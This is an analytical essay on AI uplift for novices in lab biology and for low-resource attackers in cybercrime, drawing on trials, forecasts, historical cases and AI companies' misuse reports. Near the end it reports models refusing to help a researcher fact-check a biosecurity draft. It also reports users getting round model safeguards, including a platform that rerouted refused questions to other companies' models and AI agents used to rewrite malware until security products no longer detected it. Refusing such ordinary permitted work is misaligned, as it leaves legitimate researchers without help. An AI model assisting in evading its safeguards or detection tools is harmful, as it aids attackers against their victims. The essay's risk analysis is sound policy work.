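With five people in each group, one person's bad day could produce that difference. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot does not show what novices can do alone. The staff's observations are more useful. An earlier version let volunteers talk to the AI and show it their bench on camera, and the model repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The later, text-based version avoided this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

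### Much larger gains on a screen

AI helped novices far more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered many written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, with or without AI.

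Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio. Even with AI, novices got more than four in five answers wrong, though the questions were hard for specialists too. On one test of practical virology, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent.

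Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

AI working alone often did better than a novice using it. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, experts scored 33 per cent, and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. The Kenyan clinical officers similarly left good advice unused. On one set of short-answer questions, however, novices with AI beat every model working alone.

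AI made no clear difference in a long virology task, where novices scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that the task depended on, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, which was finding the right information. The result is shaky because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle overall, as about 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

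The two studies used models of the same generation, yet AI multiplied success by about three and a half in on-screen tests and by perhaps 1.4 at the bench. One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill. Another is that a test question gives the model all the information it needs, whereas at the bench a novice has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Of the people who had AI in the laboratory trial, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, so the model had no image of their work. Comparing the two ratios can't separate these explanations, because both would make AI look less useful in a laboratory.

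### Bad plans that looked like clumsy hands

Part of the DNA task required no laboratory work. Before starting the experiment, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them. Anyone who chose wrongly would fail, however good their laboratory technique.

Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people with AI asked for materials, and 56 of those asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded. If those 56 had the right plan, about four in five of them failed in the laboratory, which would make tacit skill a major barrier.

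Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. This reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Here is what happened to the 77, judged by each person's last attempt:

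| Outcome in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Started without a workable plan | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Bad planning stopped nearly twice as many people as bad laboratory work did. The AI models contributed to the bad planning by often giving wrong advice on a question that a computer can answer, where they should have been strongest.

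The 41 per cent is a best case, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. If so, the people with bad plans would have succeeded less often even with good plans. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, so hands-on skill still mattered a good deal.

The reanalysis also covers only the AI group, and nobody has yet counted how many people in the internet group used a workable plan. In the original records, people without AI chose the right materials about as often as people with it, but those records have the flaw that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Wrong advice can therefore explain why AI failed to help, but there is no evidence that it left people worse off than searching the internet.

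SecureBio had a position to defend, since it had published its essay on the "myth" of tacit knowledge nine days earlier and Mak worked on both. But the new counts are based on what participants wrote down at the time, and they correct an error in the original records that needed correcting whatever one's view of tacit knowledge.

The cell task supports the same conclusion. Researchers had expected it to be hard because it requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of novices managed it in eight weeks with only the internet. They could learn it from videos and repeated attempts, whereas many novices failed a task that began with a planning problem. This supports Jia and colleagues on the easier end of their scale. It also suggests that basic handling was a lower barrier than many people assumed,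 even without AI.

### Putting unspoken knowledge into words

AI may also make some tacit knowledge explicit. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied how mathematics tutors respond to young pupils' mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their explanations into a short list of steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, real conversations in which a novice and an expert had each responded to the same mistake, and asked it to write its own list of steps from what the experts did.

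The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and randomly gave them the AI's steps, the steps the experts had described themselves, or no guidance, with about 90 people per group. Everyone wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Novices given the AI's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those given the experts' steps. The improvement depended on GPT-4o learning from the experts' behaviour, which it could not do when it wrote the steps without seeing any conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies and could have favoured its own style, so the researchers had experienced tutors rate a sample for comparison.

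The AI used observations of the experts to explain a skill they could not fully explain themselves. This weakens the usual assumption that know-how can pass only from person to person. For example, a hospital could, in principle, learn from its best nurses' notes what they look for in a feverish child, and teach those rules to new recruits.

The method needs a record of what experts do, though. Tutors' work consists of words, so it leaves a transcript, but a technician's manual work does not. Researchers would need many recordings of good and bad technique, and novices would still have to practise the resulting advice. The study is therefore more relevant to expert judgement, which takes years to learn, than to manual skill.

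### Where current models are still weak

The newest AI models already have some of the judgement that experts use in laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose what to do next. The researchers marked their answers against about 20 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had actually decided.

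The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was in identifying which part of it mattered. A laboratory's own choice of experiment is not always the best one, so the scores may somewhat understate the agents' ability.

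*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models understand and adapt laboratory procedures, shows a similar pattern. Models did comparatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task required tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. Trained scientists seem to find the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

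These weaknesses matter most to people doing something new. A novice following an established procedure needs little expert judgement until something goes wrong that the instructions don't cover. Judgement about common failures is already partly written down, and on Jia and colleagues' scale it takes at most months to learn.

### What a new trial would find

The laboratory trial tested models that are more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions, which novices often ask, much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift.

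By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the AI group's success rate on the DNA task from 16 per cent to between about 24 and 32 per cent. The higher figure is for the case where all 31 people who started with a bad plan had been given a good one and had then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate as the others. The lower figure is for the case where they were less capable and succeeded half as often.

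The gain for the whole workflow would be smaller. Only 18 per cent of the AI group succeeded at producing the virus, which was one of the three tasks, so fixing the DNA advice could have raised full completion from 5 per cent to at most 18, and probably to much less. To go higher, newer models would also have to help with the production task, and no one has published a similar reanalysis of why people failed there.

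After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected the share of an AI group finishing a trial to rise slowly, to 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030, according to Parry and colleagues. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, so they may have blamed hands-on difficulty for failures that came from bad advice. But they had also greatly overestimated AI's help in their first forecasts.

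Higher scores on knowledge tests would not show whether AI can replace hands-on skill, because models were already outscoring experts on many of these tests when the trial took place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology, with no distinct step change from earlier ones. Knowledge tests also tend to be tidier than everyday laboratory work, which involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 tasks built on raw data.

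Uplift could rise as people get better at using AI, as well as when models improve. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the research group METR (2026), thinks trials like this may understate what AI can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. A strongly motivated person with a year to spare would have more time to learn than a paid volunteer. There may be other explanations for the gap between tests and trials, and the co-author still thinks the result showed a lower risk than most experts had inferred from tests.

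The same post proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, so any single trial is out of date almost at once. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. But most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is fairly easy once people are in the laboratory.

The size of new trials would matter as much as their frequency. If current models raised completion to 12 per cent, another trial with 153 people would miss the effect nearly two times in three. A new trial could also include a group with a human instructor and no AI. If that group did far better than novices with AI, it would mean that teachers pass on something that models don't. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed needed better advice, a teacher beside them or a few more weeks of practice.

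## Estimating how much AI helps attackers with few resources

The laboratory trials measured how much AI helps beginners with particular tasks. Security officials need to know the chance that somebody uses AI to carry out an attack that would have failed without it. Calculating that chance from the trial results takes several more estimates, most of which are little better than guesses.

### From uplift to risk

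Suppose an attack has four stages that must all succeed, with success rates of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. As in the O-ring model, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these rates.

| Invented case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| AI raises the first stage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
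| AI makes the second stage certain | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% |

A trial of the first stage alone would find that AI raised success from 10 to 40 per cent. The chance of completing the whole attack also rises fourfold, but about 97 attempts in 100 still fail. An attacker without the equipment for the third stage has a success rate of zero there, so even with the same uplift, their chance of completing the attack stays at zero.

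The calculation also assumes that people who pass one stage are no better than others at the next. But those who get through a hard stage unaided are probably unusually capable. If the people who passed the first stage only because of AI were half as likely to pass the third, 2 per cent of attempts would succeed instead of 3.2 per cent.

The risk also depends on how many people try. If 100 people attempt the attack, AI's help with the first stage raises the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 3.2. If the better odds lead three times as many people to try, the number rises to 9.6, and if fear of detection deters half of the original 100, it is 1.6. A trial can't measure how many people would try, because it recruits and pays its participants.

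Parry and colleagues asked the people who had forecast the Active Site trial's results how likely it was that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After learning that AI had not helped novices finish the trial's tasks, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

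The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group finished, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift only about doubled the estimated risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3 per cent. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose 0.2 points of the original 0.3 come from things that novices' skill doesn't affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories, and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to novices' success. The total is then 0.7 per cent with five times the success and 1.2 per cent with ten times. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and their estimates are hard to check because such outbreaks are so rare.

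### What money and staff did not buy

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive known outside a government. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In the early 1990s, the cult released what the programme had made several times and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody.

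Much of this account comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the cult would have failed for several separate reasons. In terms of the invented attack, more than one stage had a success rate near zero, so fixing a single shortage would have achieved little.

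Bleek also thinks the cult's incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. A good AI adviser might have caught some of the technical mistakes but would probably have helped less with the cult's management. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that senior members exaggerated their progress to please the leader, and that fear of the police made them shelve the work several times.

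Governments have also struggled to develop biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies these weapons at George Mason University, argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that such programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her earlier article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), attributes this to intangible factors that affect how knowledge spreads among the people involved. These factors held back South Africa's small programme and Aum's, as well as larger ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse by limiting who can learn from whom.

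She thinks AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). Models have improved a great deal since then. AI might also make secrecy easier, because a group can consult a model on its own machine without telling anyone else what it is doing, although its members would still need hands-on laboratory practice.

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues more broadly that who adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so most navies countered them with submarines and missiles instead. Nuclear weapons take a great deal of money but less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to take up, and Horowitz uses this to explain why the Provisional IRA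 never adopted it and al-Qaeda did.

Having few resources is not always a handicap. If an innovation costs little and mainly requires people to work differently, a small new group may adopt it before a large old one. AI agents seem to be this kind of innovation for computer crime, though not for biological attacks, which still require a laboratory.

### Simpler routes

The main reply to these cases is that attackers can choose an easier route. Aum turned to chemical weapons, and its attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the research on the cult, said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes hands-on skill, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS adds that the cult could buy what it needed for the chemical work on the open market.

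This makes Aum's biological failure less reassuring, but it does not show that AI adds much to simpler attacks. Attackers need AI less when instructions are easy to find and follow, and AI can't replace the years of practice that some work requires. It should help most with tasks that are hard to work out but fairly easy to carry out once the instructions are clear, such as writing software.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell already had the hardware and some expertise, and it test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the cell was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell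 ever fielded a working weapon.

### Why computer crime is different

Someone who breaks into computers needs a computer, an internet connection and perhaps some paid AI use. The intruder learns almost immediately whether an attempt worked, as a programmer does when running new code. The intruder usually loses little from a failed attempt, so they can try something else or move on to another victim.

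AI can increase computer crime without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose an intruder spends ten hours on each target and gets into 2 per cent of them. In 1,000 hours, the intruder attacks 100 targets and breaks into two. If AI agents cut the intruder's own work to half an hour per target and the success rate stays the same, the intruder can attack 2,000 targets in that time and break into 40. Uplift per attempt is 1, but there are 20 times as many victims.

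Anthropic's cases look fairly similar. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked, and used tens of millions of stolen records to build a service that searches by name for people linked to a political movement. The activist paid nothing for the AI, because the campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

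Other intruders, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another suspected member broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Operators often gave the AI a general goal without understanding the victim's systems.

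In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign, apparently backed by a state, in which AI carried out much of the attack. By August 2026, it had found similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals, helped by free downloadable software. Small criminals adopted these methods less than a year after states did.

### How much skill did the intruders have?

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that "orchestration", the ability to coordinate AI tools across the steps of an attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers, and that technical skill no longer does. Cheap AI has thus made technical skill less scarce and orchestration more valuable, and people with little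 money can presumably learn orchestration.

The evidence has large gaps. The 832 accounts were the ones with enough detail to analyse, and the 2026 cases are the most notable that Anthropic found, so neither group is typical. Anthropic's investigators judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but nobody has watched similar people attempt the same work without AI for comparison. Some of the attackers were also well trained. One group that targeted about 50 organisations included two Chinese computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

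People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and worked out how to make money from it. Most of the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated software, so a careful organisation could stop many of them. Some attackers were careless, and one left his own server and access codes exposed. Another tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

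Political propaganda faced a different shortage, a lack of audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to help cheaply fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real readers seem to have responded. Of the nine influence campaigns in the report, the ones with the widest reach were those where state media already had radio or television channels.

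### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whether AI's help to novices or to experts matters more for biological risk. There are far more novices than experts, so even if only a tiny share of novices want to do harm, they could outnumber the dangerous experts. Suppose a country has 100 million people without training and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass deaths. That makes 100 novices and, on average, 0.1 experts. The two groups are equally dangerous only if an expert is 1,000 times as likely to succeed. If they start out equally dangerous and AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed and experts twice as likely, most of the risk then comes from novices.

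Nobody knows whether the true figure is 100, 1,000 or 100,000. The example also assumes that training and intent are unrelated, which is unclear. Bleek identifies only two known efforts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One was Aum's, run by somebody with graduate training. The other was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which investigators there concluded had come from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

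People who put experts first also argue that a trial that waits for novices to succeed gives a late warning, because a biologist stuck on one step can use a model's advice long before a beginner can. People who expect AI to widen the gap see the same pattern among firms, where those that already have the complements gain first. Others argue that experts have less to gain, since they know much of what the model would tell them.

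Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biology cases, and every user was a working scientist. Three studied dangerous viruses and two studied toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Anthropic reported about Claude's part |
|---|---|
| Mosquito-borne virus | Safeguards blocked the requests behind a grant application; the platform serving the scientists later sent refused questions to other companies' models |
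| Bird flu | Weeks of help, mostly clerical, from Anthropic's weakest models |
| Relatives of smallpox | A complete grant application drafted in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, and bacterial and viral proteins (two cases) | Work went ahead largely unhindered |

These cases seem at first to support those who worry about experts. Anthropic explains that its biology filter aims to keep novices from making known weapons, so it mostly let through the scientists' work on new toxins. Safeguards designed to limit how much AI helps novices can therefore miss experts.

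But the cases don't show that AI made any of the scientists more dangerous. Using AI to write an application in an hour may save a researcher several weeks of desk work, but the experiments take as long as before. Anthropic judged the uplift in the bird flu case to be limited. The cases are also a poor guide to how many novices ask AI for help with weapons, because a beginner who asks openly is refused, and there is little reason to publish a case study of a refusal.

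Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The scientists hid their locations, possibly because they were doing secret military work, or possibly because they wanted the best tools in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A review of 30 days of use linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

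*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who named lower barriers for less-skilled people and states as AI's main threat. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial are a reason not to rely too heavily on such surveys.

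### What tests can and cannot tell regulators

AI companies mostly judge biological risk by giving their models exams. Low scores were fairly good evidence of safety when the best models scored below experts, but the best models no longer do. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article for METR by a co-author of a trial that tested novices on laboratory work. In that trial, a few months later, novices with models of that generation did no better than other novices at finishing the work.

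Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that models soon reach top scores on the published ones, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. The tests also leave out many complications of real work, so a top score is hard to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Many questions no longer distinguish between models, but a harder set still does. Recent gains are concentrated in those harder questions, which researchers think matter most for real risk, though that link is still theoretical.

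A trial comes closer to real conditions, but the METR author warns that the Active Site trial covered only one kind of threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. A trial of experts would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, and because success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Original research would also need stricter oversight.

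The author thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them, because a trial costs a similar amount to a leading written test, which costs about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The results would also give policymakers a baseline for judging later findings, such as a trial in which AI raised completion by 15 percentage points.

The regular trials that the author proposes make sense only if companies can act on a bad result. They can tighten the safeguards on models they host, but not on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The author therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. In the United States, companies decide for themselves whether to do so. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, whom Gounder quotes, noted in September 2026 that no federal policy required an assessment of these risks.

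### Defenders are short of complements too

AI also helps people protect their computers, and a poor ministry can ask a chatbot how to secure its network as easily as a bank can. But acting on the answer takes staff, up-to-date equipment and someone with the authority to switch a system off for repairs.

The difference shows when a software company publishes a security fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. In a hypothetical case, this used to take them 30 days and takes two with AI. GLM-5.3 has done this kind of work on Firefox.

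| Defender | Time to install the fix | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a security team | 5 days | 0 | 3 |
| Ministry with one technician | 90 days | 60 | 88 |
| The same ministry, if an AI agent installs fixes | 10 days | — | 8 |

Faster attackers hurt both defenders, but they hurt the ministry much more. The last row shows that AI could also leave the ministry safer than before, provided the ministry has a list of its machines and trusts an AI agent to change them. Many organisations with one technician don't have such a list.

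Well-funded attackers also gain from AI. In the September report, Anthropic describes a group with suspected ties to Russian intelligence that used AI agents to detect when security products recognised its software and to rewrite the software until they no longer did. The group also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. This group was probably a bigger problem for the authority than lone criminals using cheap AI.

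Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, reviewed hundreds of papers on the gap between biosecurity tests and real risk. In Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, he describes asking AI agents to fact-check his draft. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he gave up and checked it himself.

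Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. These would probably stop some of the misuse that filters miss. But scientists would have to prove that they are legitimate, which is easier at a well-known American university than at a small public health laboratory in Malawi.
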